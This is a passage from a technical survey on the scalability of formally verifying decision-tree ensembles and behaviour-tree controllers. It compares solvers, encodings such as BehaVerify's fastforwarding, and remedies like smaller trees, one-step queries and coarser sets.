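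Later tools have raised this limit considerably. For questions about small changes to a digit image, the pruning step of Devos and colleagues removed about 80% of roughly 5,000 leaves, and an SMT solver could then handle ensembles of up to 50 trees in under a minute. Veritas, a specialised solver, is faster than Z3. Schubert and Höller's 2026 proofs cover complete runs of a controller with 30 trees of depth up to 15, though only for a planning problem with whole-number variables.

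Solving time depends on more than model size, as another experiment by Devos and colleagues shows. They used a 30-tree model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year and searched for two people who differ only in sex but get opposite predictions, both with confidence of at least p. For p up to 0.8 the solver found such pairs, and above 0.85 it proved that none exist. Between these values it did not finish within 20 minutes. If safety checks behave similarly, it will be harder to prove that a controller stays within a limit when it comes close to that limit.

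### How much the encoding can change

Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) used behaviour trees in *BehaVerify* to measure the effect of the encoding alone. A behaviour tree runs its nodes in order, and each node's result (success, failure or "still running") determines which node runs next. One pass through the tree is a *tick*.

The obvious encoding uses one transition per node visit. Its states must therefore record which node is active and what each leaf last reported. BehaVerify's alternative, called *fastforwarding*, works out the result of the whole tick in advance and writes it as a single transition, so these intermediate records disappear. The same model checker ran both versions of a test problem, with a limit of five minutes:

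| Nodes | Time with fastforwarding | Time with one transition per visit | Possible states with fastforwarding | Possible states with one transition per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0.02 s | 0.62 s | 2⁸ | 2⁷¹ |
| 135 | 0.06 s | 4.62 s | 2⁹ | 2¹²³ |
| 263 | 0.11 s | 53 s | 2¹⁰ | 2²²⁷ |
| 519 | 0.24 s | Timeout | 2¹¹ | – |
| 2,055 | 2.24 s | Timeout | 2¹³ | – |

The versions with and without fastforwarding gave the same answers wherever both finished. Most of the possible states in the slower version, the one without fastforwarding, are unreachable. With 263 nodes, the system can reach only about 2¹⁶ states, but that is still almost a hundred times as many as with fastforwarding.

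The idea carries over to SMT solvers, but the times do not, because these models have finitely many states and the checker uses decision diagrams. The formula T from the earlier sections already covers the whole path from root to leaf in one step. With a separate transition for each test and one for the plant, ten control steps of a tree of depth 7 would need 80 transitions instead of 10.

Redesigning the controller can also speed up verification. Serbinowska and colleagues rewrote a drone's behaviour tree to store its memory in shared variables rather than in individual nodes. Checking that the drone stays within its height limits then took 0.48 seconds instead of 87.

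### Which cost each remedy removes

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller trees | Leaves per step | Possibly a worse controller |
| One-step queries | Horizon | Someone has to find an invariant |
| Specialised solvers | Time spent on leaf combinations across trees | Restrictions on the constraints they accept |
| Coarser sets | Number of cases to track | False alarms |

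Smaller trees help most over long horizons. DAgger's Atari Pong tree has about ten times as many leaves as VIPER's, so it has about 10¹⁰ times as many leaf sequences over ten steps. This is an upper limit on the difference in work, because many leaves share an action and runs may never reach some leaves. Merging leaves with the same action, as VESPA does, therefore reduces the work.

One-step queries remove the exponent. For toy Pong, an ordinary inductive invariant would replace 240⁴⁰ mode sequences with 240 modes. But the invariant itself can add many cases to each query. If it is a union of ten boxes in four dimensions, a state lies outside it only if it is beyond at least one of the eight sides of every box, which gives up to 8¹⁰ combinations (about a billion) per mode. A simple invariant that excludes the bad states is therefore more useful than a precise one.

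Specialised solvers don't improve the worst case, but they spend much less time on each combination. Search order can matter as much as the solver. When VoTE explored the smaller part of each split first, it found contradictions sooner. On one random forest for digit images, this cut the time from 23,718 to 2,141 seconds.

**Coarser sets** avoid enumerating combinations of leaves by ignoring how the trees depend on each other. VoTE can bound an ensemble's output from below by adding up the smallest value in each tree, and from above by adding up the largest. For 25 full trees of depth 10, it reads 25,600 leaves instead of considering 2²⁵⁰ combinations. For the random forests, it proved within a fraction of a second that every predicted probability lies between 0 and 1. For gradient boosting, the bounds were too loose and VoTE needed the exact method, which took up to 8,750 seconds for the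 vehicle data and was not feasible for the digit images.

Set propagation involves a similar trade-off. The three-leaf cart-pole tree of Schilling and colleagues could in theory produce 3²⁵ sets, about 850 billion, over 25 control periods. The proof succeeded because most sets stayed on one side of each threshold. When sets often cross thresholds, merging them limits their number but can cause false alarms.

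Predicate abstraction with Veritas combines one-step queries, a specialised solver and coarse groups of states, so the number of groups is the main remaining limit on how well it scales.
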